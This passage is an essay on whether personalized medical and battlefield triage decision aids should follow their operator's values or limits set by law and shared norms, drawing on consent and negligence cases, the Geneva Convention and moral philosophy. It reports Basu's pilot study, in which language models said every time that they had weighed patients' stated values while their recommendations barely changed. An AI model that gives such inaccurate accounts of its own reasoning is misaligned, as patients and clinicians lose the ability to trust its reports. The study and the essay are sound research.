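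Delegating decisions to an aid that is no more accurate than its operator can still be justified if it extends care to more patients. McVay and colleagues suggest using aligned AI as an emergency back-up, or to let a medic cover more patients. Without the aid, a patient whom no medic can reach may get no care at all. But an aid that decides for many patients can also repeat the same mistake with all of them.

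This reasoning requires some idea of how far the aid's values are from the operator's. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares her goal or works against it. She can limit the AI, for example by fixing the share of each group that it may treat. They show that if she knows nothing about how likely the treatment is to succeed, any freedom that improves the best case worsens the worst case by the same amount. Giving the AI more freedom then helps on average only if it is more likely to share her goal than to work against it. An aid that gets a medic's priorities slightly wrong isn't working against the medic, so this is a much harsher test than most personalized aids would face. The test matters more for an aid that nobody supervises.

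Herrmann and colleagues measure every gain and loss by the values of the person who delegates. This works for Alice because she keeps whatever is in the box. But when a medic delegates a triage decision, the gains and losses fall mostly on other people. If she thinks blameless patients should come first, an aid that makes the thief wait scores better by this measure, and his survival counts only as much as she thinks it should.

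## What limits do patients' rights, law and professional rules already set?

A triage medic decides for strangers, so her values are not the only ones that count. The same is true of a doctor with a single patient. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age with no known medical cause. Two years of daily growth hormone injections might make him 2 centimetres taller, or might do nothing, and they carry a small risk of side effects. The boy may think even a chance of 2 centimetres is worth it, but his doctor, parents and insurer may disagree.

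A language model can produce arguments for any of them. *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) describes a similar case that Kohane presented that year. GPT-4 recommended the hormone when told to assess the boy as a specialist, and gave scientific reasons for refusing it when told to take an insurer's perspective. An aid fitted to the doctor would always answer from her point of view, but the law limits how often she may act on that answer.

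### Consent and the patient's own values

In Britain, the main limit comes from the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her baby was larger than usual. In a vaginal birth, there was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this, because she expected that diabetic women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in mothers' interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. The court found that the doctor should have disclosed the risk and that Mrs Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean.

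One of the judges, Lady Hale, wrote that the doctor's view seemed to her to be a belief that vaginal birth is morally preferable, rather than a purely medical judgment. An aid fitted to this doctor's consultations would have learned to leave the risk out, and it would have scored high on a measure of how well it matched the doctor.

Under the judgment, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part from an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye risked going blind in the other. That risk mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

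The law therefore already requires a kind of personalization, but to the patient, who may not be the aid's user. The judges wrote that a risk's materiality can't be reduced to percentages, because it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and how much she wants the benefit. That rules out the simplest way to program an aid, a fixed cutoff such as mentioning only the risks above 1%, because it would sometimes leave out the risk that mattered most to her.

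The threshold formula used for Dr Moss and Dr Reed shows that an aid can be right about both the risk and the doctor, yet give a patient bad advice because it applies the doctor's values instead of the patient's. Suppose Moss, who treats once the risk reaches 20%, has a patient who dreads the side effects and thinks needless treatment does as much harm as needed treatment does good. The patient's threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%. If his risk is 35%, a perfect copy of Moss will recommend the treatment. But treating 100 patients like him would help 35 and harm 65, so by his own values he should refuse.

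Consent has limits. Lady Hale noted that a patient can't force a doctor to offer treatment that the doctor considers futile. Doctors may also withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, and they needn't consult an unconscious patient who requires urgent treatment. Consent also doesn't settle a choice between patients. The injured thief may refuse treatment, but wanting to be treated first doesn't give him priority over the bystander, who presumably wants the same.

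### How far a patient's words move a recommendation

A decision aid may make little use of what a doctor tells it about a patient's wishes. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and the other had chest discomfort. Each case included either one of 12 statements from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

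| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

Every model reported every time that it had acknowledged the patient's values. Yet the models' average rating changes were only 13–27% of the possible 4 points. (Basu also gives a range of 3–7%, which doesn't fit his index.) The models' starting ratings differed by up to 1.5 points, more than any model's average change. In these two cases, a hospital's choice of model could affect the recommendation more than the patient's wishes did.

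A small change in the rating isn't necessarily a fault. A patient who worries about cost may still need the same heart tests, and Basu had no standard for how much each statement should change the rating. The direction of the change is more informative. For 8 of the 12 statements, he could say in advance whether the treatment should become more or less aggressive, and in more than a third of those tests Gemini's rating stayed the same or moved the wrong way.

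The study is a pilot that ran each combination once and had the models rate their own recommendations. Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better to the patient, using only the chest case. Two helped a little. One required the model to score each option on several criteria, and the other had it disclose its own leanings. Each raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four of eight statements to five.

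Basu's prompts contained nothing about the doctor. Other experiments show that stored facts about a user can strongly influence a model's answers, so a patient's single sentence might have even less effect in an aid that also holds a detailed profile of the doctor using it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### A predictor fitted to the patient

An unconscious patient can't state any preference. Basu cites a 2024 proposal by Earp and colleagues for a personalized patient preference predictor, a language model that would estimate what such a patient would choose if she could speak. The model would be fitted to her, perhaps using her own writing and earlier medical decisions.

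The predictor is at least meant to predict the right person's values, but it has many of the same problems as a copy of a doctor. A patient's past choices reflect false beliefs and passing moods as well as her values. If she has never been seriously ill, she has made few relevant choices, and illness may change what she wants. A language model could fill these gaps with its own leanings, and the different starting points in Basu's table suggest that the prediction would then depend on which model the hospital had bought. Builders could test the predictor on patients who can answer, but those patients may differ from those who can't.

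A moral objection would also remain even if the forecasts were more accurate. Correctly predicting that a patient would agree to an operation is not the same as getting her agreement, because she has not considered the matter and decided.

The objection that a prediction isn't the patient's own decision would be decisive if she could be asked. When she is unconscious, the alternative is a guess by a relative or a doctor, which isn't her decision either. The predictor then only needs to be more accurate than they are, and their guesses may reflect what they would want for themselves. An aid fitted to the doctor would make that problem worse, since it is designed to reproduce the doctor's preferences.

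### Minority views in negligence law

A doctor must choose and carry out a treatment competently, even if the patient agrees to it. In England, the test of competence comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient who suffered a fracture during electroconvulsive therapy. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* recounts how the expert witnesses disagreed. One psychiatrist called it "foolhardy" not to have held the patient down, and said he always warned patients about the therapy's dangers. Others supported the doctor and thought there was no need to warn patients about fractures.

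In the Bolam case, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a critical comment in a Singapore law journal, describes how English courts applied this test to the case of Patrick Bolitho.

Patrick was two years old and in hospital with breathing difficulties. A nurse and a ward sister reported two alarming episodes to the doctor in charge, who didn't come. Patrick then had a cardiac arrest, suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority accepted that the doctor should have come or sent someone. But the doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so his mother's negligence claim could succeed only if leaving the tube out would have been negligent. Five experts testified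 that any competent doctor would have used the tube, and three testified that using it would have been inappropriate.

The trial judge had some sympathy with the argument that leaving out the tube was illogical, since using it was the safe option. But he decided it was not his place to choose between distinguished experts, and the claim failed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his decision in 1997.

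The Lords confirmed that a court may reject an expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", although they expected this to happen very seldom. Their example from medicine was a 1968 case, *Hucks v Cole*. A doctor knew that the septic areas on his patient's skin contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning, but he didn't give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors said they wouldn't have either. The court still found him negligent, because there was no proper reason to run a grave risk that he could have avoided easily and cheaply.

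Some American states have a similar rule, which protects a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession. Their courts disagree on whether the minority must also be fairly large.

The test for moral outliers in ValuePrism measures how far a doctor's priorities are from her colleagues'. The legal test in *Bolam* depends instead on whether a responsible group of doctors follows the same practice and can defend it, however far that practice is from the average. If no one else follows it, she risks being found negligent, and so does an operator who relies on an aid that learned it from her.

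The *Bolam* test can favour a personal aid over one that merges everyone's views. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital give a full course of a drug for an infection, while the other half avoid the drug because of its side effects. Both practices have respectable support, but an aid that averages the doses will recommend half a course, which none of the doctors thinks is right.

Negligence law is much weaker against errors that the whole profession shares. Radiologists who grade knee X-rays on the standard scale have the support of nearly all their colleagues, although the scale misses painful damage in many Black patients. If most doctors underestimate heavy drinkers' chances of survival, an operator whose aid does the same will easily find experts to support her. A court could reject their opinion, as one did in the penicillin case, but someone would first have to show that the practice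 has no logical basis. Courts also act only after a patient has been harmed, and the Bolitho case shows that a claimant may lose even when the defendant admits a failure in care.

### Which treatments the patient hears about

In *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Bolam* test to the disclosure of risks. The judges reasoned that how much a doctor tells her patients doesn't depend on medical learning, so the test would protect differences in disclosure that reflect only doctors' attitudes to "the degree of respect owed to their patients".

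That left open whether the test still applies when a doctor decides which other treatments to mention. The UK Supreme Court considered this question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mr McCulloch went into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't offer him anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home. His family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option.

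The court found for the health board. In its example, responsible doctors regard ten treatments as possible for a patient, but his own doctor considers only four reasonable. She needn't mention the other six if a responsible body of opinion supports her. But she must tell the patient about all four, not just the one she prefers, and explain their risks and advantages. She must also tell him about having no treatment if that is reasonable.

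A doctor who told patients only about the treatment her aid had picked would break this rule, even if the aid predicted her choice perfectly. The aid may, however, copy the way she narrows ten treatments to four. Another doctor could narrow the same ten to a different four with equally good support, so which treatments the patient hears about would depend on whose aid it was.

The family's lawyers objected that a doctor's assessment of what is suitable contains a value judgment that the patient may disagree with. For example, a doctor might leave an operation out of the options she presents because she thinks a 5% risk of death is too high for the relief the operation would bring. The 5% is a medical estimate, but "too high" is her own view, and the patient has no chance to reject it.

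The judges replied that the lawyers' approach might oblige a doctor to describe treatments she considers wrong for the patient. It could also bombard patients with information and leave doctors unsure what the law required of them. These worries are reasonable for a conversation in a clinic, but they apply less to software, which could list the other six treatments for any patient who asked and give the doctor's reasons for leaving them out.

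### The order of treatment in war

Only urgent medical reasons, not consent, may decide who is treated first on a battlefield. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* sets that rule and also forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions "or any other similar criteria". Earlier versions of the treaty named only nationality.

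If an aid breaks the rule by acting on a medic's merit focus or affiliation focus, it is no defence that she would have done the same without it or that respected colleagues agree with her. Article 12 has no exception for a responsible minority. It also places the duty of care on the warring party that holds the wounded, so an army that issued such an aid could hardly blame the medic alone for the result.

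The law is less clear when two soldiers have equally urgent wounds and one belongs to the medic's unit, because medical reasons don't settle who goes first. If the other soldier is an enemy, treating the comrade first looks like a distinction by nationality. If both belong to the same army, lawyers could argue about whether a soldier's unit is a "similar" criterion. The word "only" suggests that the medic shouldn't favor the comrade in either case. A decision aid could avoid the problem by choosing at random.

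The other two attributes that McVay and colleagues measured, personal safety and search or stay, mostly fall outside the rule on priority. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the wounded must receive care "to the fullest extent practicable and with the least possible delay". Conscientious medics can disagree about how much danger makes a rescue impracticable, or whether to look for more casualties before treating the ones they have. But Article 12 also forbids wilfully leaving the wounded without care, so an aid couldn't copy a medic who abandoned casualties whenever there was danger.

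### Discrimination through an aid

American hospitals must follow a federal rule on decision aids, section 92.210 of the health department's regulations. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the rule's general ban, which forbids covered health providers to use such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

According to the regulation's text, as republished by the site CustomsMobile (2024), providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of those traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The National Law Review notes that billing and scheduling tools are exempt if they have nothing to do with clinical decisions.

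If a hospital gave the doctor who prioritizes patients of one sex an aid that did the same, the hospital would probably break the general ban on discrimination, whatever her reason. It therefore doesn't have to work out whether her priority is a value or an error.

The list doesn't include blame for an injury, so the rule wouldn't stop an aid from putting drunk drivers last. It might still protect some of them, since alcohol dependence can count as a disability.

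The duty to look for tools that measure race might not cover an aid that has no information about race. But if such an aid were trained on radiologists' knee grades, it would still understate many Black patients' knee damage. Lawyers call this kind of effect disparate impact, which means that a practice looks neutral but does more harm to one group.

Protection against disparate impact is shrinking in the United States. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which the health department stops using disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Section 92.210 carries out a different law, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, and its part of the regulations was still in force in the government's online code, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs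 or Activities* (2024), as amended up to 14 July 2026. But section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the new rule may also narrow what counts as racial discrimination through a decision aid. The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, by contrast, bans indirect racial discrimination in health care unless the provider can justify the practice.

Personalization makes any such rule harder to follow. A hospital with one shared aid has one set of recommendations to examine, but if 200 doctors each have their own aid, the hospital has 200 sets to examine. A single doctor may also treat too few patients from a particular group for a pattern to show in her results.

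### Where the operator's values still have room

None of these rules fully settles what to do when medical reasons conflict. Suppose a medic finds two wounded soldiers and can treat only one at a time. The first has a 30% chance of survival if she treats him now and will die if she doesn't. The second has a 90% chance if she treats him now and a 50% chance if he waits.

| | First soldier's chance | Second soldier's chance | Expected survivors |
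|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first soldier now | 30% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Treat the second soldier now | 0% | 90% | 0.9 |

One medic might go to the second soldier because that saves slightly more lives on average. Another might treat the first because he will certainly die if left and still has a chance if treated. The word "urgent" in Article 12 may favour the first soldier, but the second also loses a great deal by waiting. Neither medic is choosing by merit, unit or race, and each could probably find responsible colleagues who agree with her. An aid fitted to either medic could decide as she would.

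A doctor with one conscious patient has less room to apply her own values, because the patient uses his to decide whether to accept a treatment. She still has some say over which treatments are reasonable. The professional guidance that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Montgomery* also lets her recommend one, as long as she doesn't pressure him to accept it. An aid could help her form that recommendation, but the patient should then know that its answer reflects her priorities. Otherwise, he may mistake it for an independent second opinion.

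In the remaining cases, the operator has no right to insist that an aid follow her own values. A hospital or an army can adopt a protocol for these cases, for example that medics always save as many lives as they can. Every medic's aid would then have to send her to the second soldier.

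## Should there be limits that no operator's values can override?

A protocol that sends every medic to the second soldier overrides the values of any medic who would have gone to the first. An army may have the right to do this, but that doesn't show that it should. Whether an aid should ever depart from its operator's sincerely held values is a moral question.

### The case for following the operator

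One argument starts from responsibility:

1. The operator answers for the decision.
2. Nobody should have to answer for a decision based on values she rejects.
3. So the aid should decide by the operator's values.

The second premise appeals to moral integrity. A medic who thinks the worst hurt should be treated first would have good reason to complain if her aid put blameless patients first and she had to defend the result to the thief's family. But professionals regularly answer for decisions they made under rules they would not have written. Integrity is also a better reason for letting someone refuse to act than for helping her act. A medic who can't in good conscience treat the thief last may ignore an aid that recommends it, but the army doesn't have to supply a tool that helps a medic treat him last just because her own values favor it.

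Answering for a decision also involves giving reasons to the people it affects. An operator who tells a wounded stranger "I care more about my own unit" explains why the stranger had to wait, but gives him no reason to accept it.

Another argument starts from an idea Gabriel takes from the philosopher John Rawls, that reasonable people can hold different beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true morality probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. That seems to favour letting each operator use her own values.

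Reasonable disagreement about values would be a good reason for the aid to follow the medic's own values if her decisions affected only her. But in triage, somebody's values get imposed on others whatever the aid does. If it follows the medic's, her values help determine whether the thief lives or dies, though he may reasonably hold different ones. Reasonable disagreement is therefore as much a problem for the medic's priorities as for the army's, and it is a better reason to look for rules that she and the thief could both accept than to follow her values.

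Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, give a different reason to favor the individual's values, which is that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. Racist intuitions distort the judgments even of people who believe in equality. Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that gathers the relevant facts and works out what a user ought to do, given the moral principles she has chosen. If she can't state her principles, the software asks her about various situations and derives rules from her answers. It always gives the same advice for the same principles and facts.

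Such an adviser would help a medic who believes that severity should come first but tends to favour patients she likes. It might also change her mind. In one of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples, a user who wants to do as much good as possible learns that he should give most of his income to charity. He may decide to give more than he had planned, or that he doesn't hold the principle after all. A medic with a high merit focus might reconsider if her adviser told her to leave a drunk driver bleeding to death while she splinted his victim's wrist.

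But consistency does no good if the principles are bad, and Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that the adviser would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. So they add "moral filters", set with the help of moral experts, which would stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal, for example. They compare the filters to the basic rules that liberal societies already enforce on everyone. The filters will sometimes block the right advice, because killing can be justified, for instance to stop someone who is about to blow up a building. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that such cases are very rare, and that a user who knows about the filters can still act on her own judgment.

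*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which describes a later design that uses several language models, treats this proposal as the foundational model of a moral adviser. So even the founding proposal for an aid that follows its user's values sets limits that those values can't override. But the reply about rare cases works only if someone can overrule the filters, and the second phase of In the Moment aims for aids that decide with no human in the loop.

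Some critics think such advisers shouldn't give verdicts at all. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, they object that people's values keep changing with experience and culture, and they want software that prompts users to examine their own assumptions. A medic with two casualties in front of her has no time to examine her assumptions, though she could do so in training.

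### Values that should not count

Giubilini and Savulescu leave most of the content of their filters to the experts. Philosophers and economists have long debated a similar problem in utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy is the one that produces the most welfare. Many economists measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that this measure can't distinguish between the benefit a starving man gets from food and the benefit he gets from indulging his sadism.

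Large numbers make the problem worse. Suppose expelling a member of a hated minority lowers his welfare by 1,000 units and raises the welfare of each person who hates him by 1 unit. If 1,001 people hate him, expelling him increases total welfare. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare dismissed such cases as unrealistic. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) replies that ordinary cases raise the same problem, since counting people's intolerance could tip a close decision towards, say, a law that discriminates against gay people.

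John Harsanyi, an economist and himself a utilitarian, responded by leaving out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Chang sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Other people's preferences matter to us morally because we owe everyone goodwill.
2. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice.
3. So malicious preferences have no claim on us.

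Harsanyi excludes only a person's malicious preferences and still counts everything else she wants. A decision aid could therefore ignore a medic's hatred of thieves and still follow her attitude to risk.

Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering" and thinks we should try it before turning to rights that protect people from others' preferences. The choice affects what an aid does. Suppose the thief has a right not to wait behind anyone less badly hurt. An aid that respects this right but otherwise follows a medic who hates thieves would still put him behind anyone equally hurt. If the aid ignored her hatred, it would need some other way to break the tie, such as a coin toss.

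Harsanyi was discussing what should count towards a society's welfare, but a decision aid doesn't add up anyone's welfare. Applying his argument to an aid requires the further premise that if nobody has a reason to satisfy a preference, a hospital has no reason to supply a tool that satisfies it. This premise is easy to accept for malicious preferences. Swaminathan and Danks likewise hold that even a personalized AI should not advance values such as a belief in racial superiority.

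But a medic who puts the bystander first may wish the thief well and think that fairness requires him to wait. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader test that would exclude her view too. It counts personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, but not external preferences, which are about what other people get. If external preferences count, he argued, a person's chances depend partly on how much others like him or approve of his way of life. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences fails to show equal concern for the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Dworkin that external preferences should not count, but thinks that excluding them has to rest on a commitment to equal concern for everyone affected.

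In triage, Dworkin's test would exclude almost all of a medic's priorities, including her wish to treat the worst hurt first, because they concern what other people get. Her concern for her own safety would be about the only attribute left to personalize. Chang mentions a narrower test from another legal scholar, C. Edwin Baker, which excludes external preferences only if they deny that people have equal worth. This rules out the preference of the doctor who thinks the health of one sex matters more. It doesn't clearly rule out merit focus, because a medic can believe that the thief's life is worth as much as anyone's and that he has forfeited his place in the queue.

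### Rules that people with different values could accept

Gabriel takes another idea from Rawls, the overlapping consensus, which is a set of principles that people with different values can all accept, each for their own reasons. One person may oppose leaving the wounded to die because she believes life is sacred, and another because she would want the same protection. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis for such a consensus worldwide.

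He also describes a trade-off that is a problem for any floor. Negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but rule out few actions. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would guide an AI in more situations but have much less support. In triage, a right not to suffer violence forbids the medic from attacking the thief but hardly affects whom she treats first. A right to health care gives both patients a claim to treatment but doesn't rank them. If the floor included a rule for every such conflict, there would be nothing left to personalize.

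A limit can be strict on one matter and leave another open, though. An aid bound by the Geneva Convention's rule on who is treated first could match a medic's attitude to danger, but not her patriotism if that meant favoring her own side's wounded.

Limits that no operator can override also require far less agreement than a full set of shared values. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes an ideal case in which society has a complete ranking of every choice an AI might face. No real society has such a ranking, but people who would each treat six casualties in a different order might still all agree that nobody may order them by race.

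Whoever sets these limits may build in their own bias. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found broad agreement on principles such as transparency, fairness and avoiding harm. More of the documents came from companies than from any other source, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. The meaning of the principles also varied between documents. Limits based on these documents might look like a worldwide consensus but mostly reflect the views of businesses in rich countries.

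Voting doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that if most of the people who rate an AI's answers don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, the AI will almost certainly do harm. It suggests giving the people who would suffer most from a harm more weight, and in some cases a veto. For triage, that could mean giving more say to groups that medicine has served badly than to doctors. Somebody still has to decide who belongs to those groups. But dropping the floor wouldn't remove the bias either, because each operator would then set the rules for her own patients, and the language model's leanings would influence any decision her profile didn't cover.

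In Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment meant to prevent this kind of bias, people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Someone who might turn out to be the thief, the bystander or the medic would have little reason to let the medic decide by personal likes and dislikes. That person would probably reject merit focus too, even if they thought guilt should matter, because a medic at the roadside cannot reliably tell who is guilty.

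The veil doesn't settle every case. Take the two wounded soldiers again:

| | First soldier's chance | Second soldier's chance | Your chance if you could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first soldier now | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Treat the second soldier now | 0% | 90% | 45% |

If you cared only about your own odds, as in Harsanyi's reasoning, you would want the medic to treat the second soldier. If you wanted to protect whoever ends up worst off, as Rawls did, you would choose the first soldier, because otherwise he is certain to die. People can disagree about this even behind the veil, so an army that imposes a protocol needs some other justification, for example that medics work better together when they all follow the same plan.

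### Norms for the aid's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further than Gabriel by proposing that an AI should follow negotiated standards for its role instead of anyone's preferences. For a personal assistant, this still leaves a lot of room for personalization. A good assistant learns what its user values and helps her pursue it, but it might try to dissuade her if she wants to hurt someone out of anger, and it might refuse if she asks it to hurt someone.

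In triage, whose values a decision aid should follow depends on its role. If it is the medic's assistant, it should follow her values within limits. If it is closer to a triage officer, it should apply the standards of good triage, and the medic's views have no special authority. An aid that decides without human involvement seems more like an officer than an assistant, so the case for copying the medic's values is weakest for that kind of aid.

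If the people with a stake don't agree on any norms, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests using norms they would hypothetically agree on. It adds that disagreement does little harm if an AI hardly affects anyone except its user, because each person can then have a separate AI. Disagreement is more dangerous when an AI places large burdens on others, and the paper expresses the hope that people will then negotiate at least minimal safety standards. *Aligned with Whom?* calls such burdens externalities if the people who bear them have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. The thief's wait is an externality. Where a user eats dinner, one of Giubilini and Savulescu's main examples, mostly concerns the user, which may be why they need so few filters.

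### When the consensus is wrong

Negotiated norms can also be unjust. Gabriel says we may need to restrict how people use AI even where an oppressive practice has wide support. Some moral outliers also turn out to be reformers. One psychiatrist in the *Bolam* case always warned his patients about the dangers of electroconvulsive therapy, nearly 60 years before the *Montgomery* judgment made disclosing material risks a duty. If he had used a decision aid, a rule that pulled doctors' values towards the average could have made it disclose less about those dangers.

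A floor would not have done so, because it sets a minimum and he did more than the minimum. A floor gets in a reformer's way only if it requires something wrong or forbids something right, and a floor with fewer rules is less likely to do either.

Without a floor, an aid will follow a doctor who despises some of his patients as well as one who is ahead of her time. Nobody knows how many moral outliers are reformers and how many are just worse than their colleagues. In any case, reformers usually want to change how everyone behaves. A personal aid would have let the psychiatrist warn his own patients, but it wouldn't have helped the patients of colleagues who gave no warning.

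### Luck and uniform values

Another argument for shared limits is that a patient's fate shouldn't depend on who is on duty:

1. Two patients in the same condition should get different treatment only for a reason that has to do with them.
2. Their doctors' personal values have nothing to do with them.
3. So their treatment shouldn't depend on their doctors' personal values.

The nine intensive care specialists in Garland and Connors's study limited life support at very different rates. If the specialists' values explain even part of that difference, some patients lived or died because of which specialist was on duty.

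One reply is that the rota treats all patients equally because they face the same lottery. Suppose every doctor in one hospital gives patients a 60% chance of survival, while in another hospital half the doctors give them an 80% chance and half a 40% chance. Before you fall ill, your odds are 60% in both, so the complaint against the second hospital has to be that nobody can justify the 40% to the patient who gets it. The day she came in explains her lower chance, but she could reasonably reject it as a justification.

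As it stands, the argument would also forbid every difference that comes from doctors' values, which would end personalization, and it would allow all doctors to be equally callous. A more modest version is easier to defend. It holds that luck matters most when it decides whether a patient gets acceptable care at all, and much less when it decides which of two acceptable treatments she gets. That version supports a minimum standard of care and leaves doctors free to differ above it.

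Full uniformity is also risky. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a single powerful AI built to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would probably end in a "tyranny of creator values". A hospital's aid is much less powerful, but a similar worry applies. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, and one doctor in ten has a seriously wrong priority. If each doctor has her own aid, about 1,000 patients a year are exposed to a wrong priority. If all the doctors share one aid with a one in ten chance of having a wrong priority, the expected number is the same, but all 10,000 patients are exposed if the aid's priority is wrong.

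Bad priorities are also harder to notice in a shared aid, because everyone gets the same treatment and nothing stands out. When doctors differ, the hospital can compare their results, and a patient can ask to see someone else. In ValuePrism, four models gave patients' wishes far less weight than physicians did, so a hospital could easily buy an aid with unusual priorities. Changing the users instead of the aid has a similar drawback. Swaminathan and Danks warn that training people out of their own values would make them all alike.

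With a shared aid, a hospital that finds the error can correct it for everyone at once. Unlike a full set of uniform values, a floor fixes only a few matters and lets doctors differ on the rest. But an error on those few matters affects every patient, so the people who write a floor need better grounds for each rule than a doctor needs for her own priorities.

### Three operators

Three operators show where these positions agree. A medic treats a comrade before a stranger with worse wounds, a doctor gives patients' wishes more weight than her colleagues do, and a third operator rejects a hospital rule that courts later find unjust. The table shows whether the aid should follow each of them.

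| Position | Favours her own unit | Gives wishes more weight | Rejects an unjust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal adviser with basic filters | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Exclude only malice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclude unequal concern for others | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rules chosen behind the veil | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiated norms for the role | Probably not | Yes | Depends on who negotiates |
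| Same treatment whoever is on duty | No | No | No |

The positions differ on the medic's case because the medic favors the unit out of loyalty, not malice. According to Chang, Harsanyi at first counted the extra weight that people give to their family and friends, but later agreed with Dworkin that it should be left out. Chang would leave it out because decisions would otherwise reflect nepotism and tribalism. Behind the veil, a soldier who didn't know which unit he belonged to would accept such loyalty only if it saved more lives overall. Negotiated norms could in principle allow it, since a unit's medic is there to look after that unit. But the stranger has a stake in those norms too, and the states that negotiated the Geneva Convention decided that only medical urgency may count.

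Many people would still forgive a medic who ran to her friend first, but that doesn't mean an engineer may build the same loyalty into the medic's decision aid. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people judge these two kinds of choice differently. They asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one other miner. Of those who read about a repairman at the switch, 71.1% said he was permitted to divert the train, and the figure for a robot was the same. But only 62.9% said engineers were permitted to program a robot to do it.

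The gap between the repairman and the engineers is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050), most people approved in every version, and the dilemma had nothing to do with loyalty. Still, it makes sense to judge the engineers differently, because they decide in advance, with time to think, and their decision applies every time the situation arises. A lapse we would excuse in a frightened medic is harder to excuse when engineers have built it into her equipment.

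Nearly all the positions would allow the second doctor's respect for patients' wishes, because it isn't hostile, doesn't deny anyone's worth, and would appeal to people who didn't know whether they would be the patient. The exception is the demand for identical treatment, which would require her to listen to her patients less so that they fared no better than her colleagues' patients. A floor could still stop her when following a patient's wishes could harm other people. For example, if a psychiatric patient who has threatened his neighbour wants to go home, the decision also affects the neighbour. A rule against moral outliers would be a poor substitute for a floor here, because it might restrain her simply for being unusual.

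In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), which Chang cites, the US Supreme Court struck down laws against interracial marriage. For the third case, suppose that a few years earlier, a hospital in a state with such a law let only a legal spouse or a relative speak for an unconscious patient. A white man is brought in unconscious. The state doesn't recognize his marriage, because his wife is black. Under the hospital's rule, the doctor should ask his estranged brother, but she asks his wife.

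An aid with no floor would support her, while her colleagues, guided by their own aids, would go on asking the brother. People behind the veil would also reject the rule, since any of them might turn out to be the husband or the wife. But a floor based on the consensus in that state might well have included the rule. So the third case separates positions that base the floor on what people would accept on fair terms from positions that base it on what people do accept. A real hospital can't consult people behind a veil, and whoever writes its floor will share some of the prejudices of the time.

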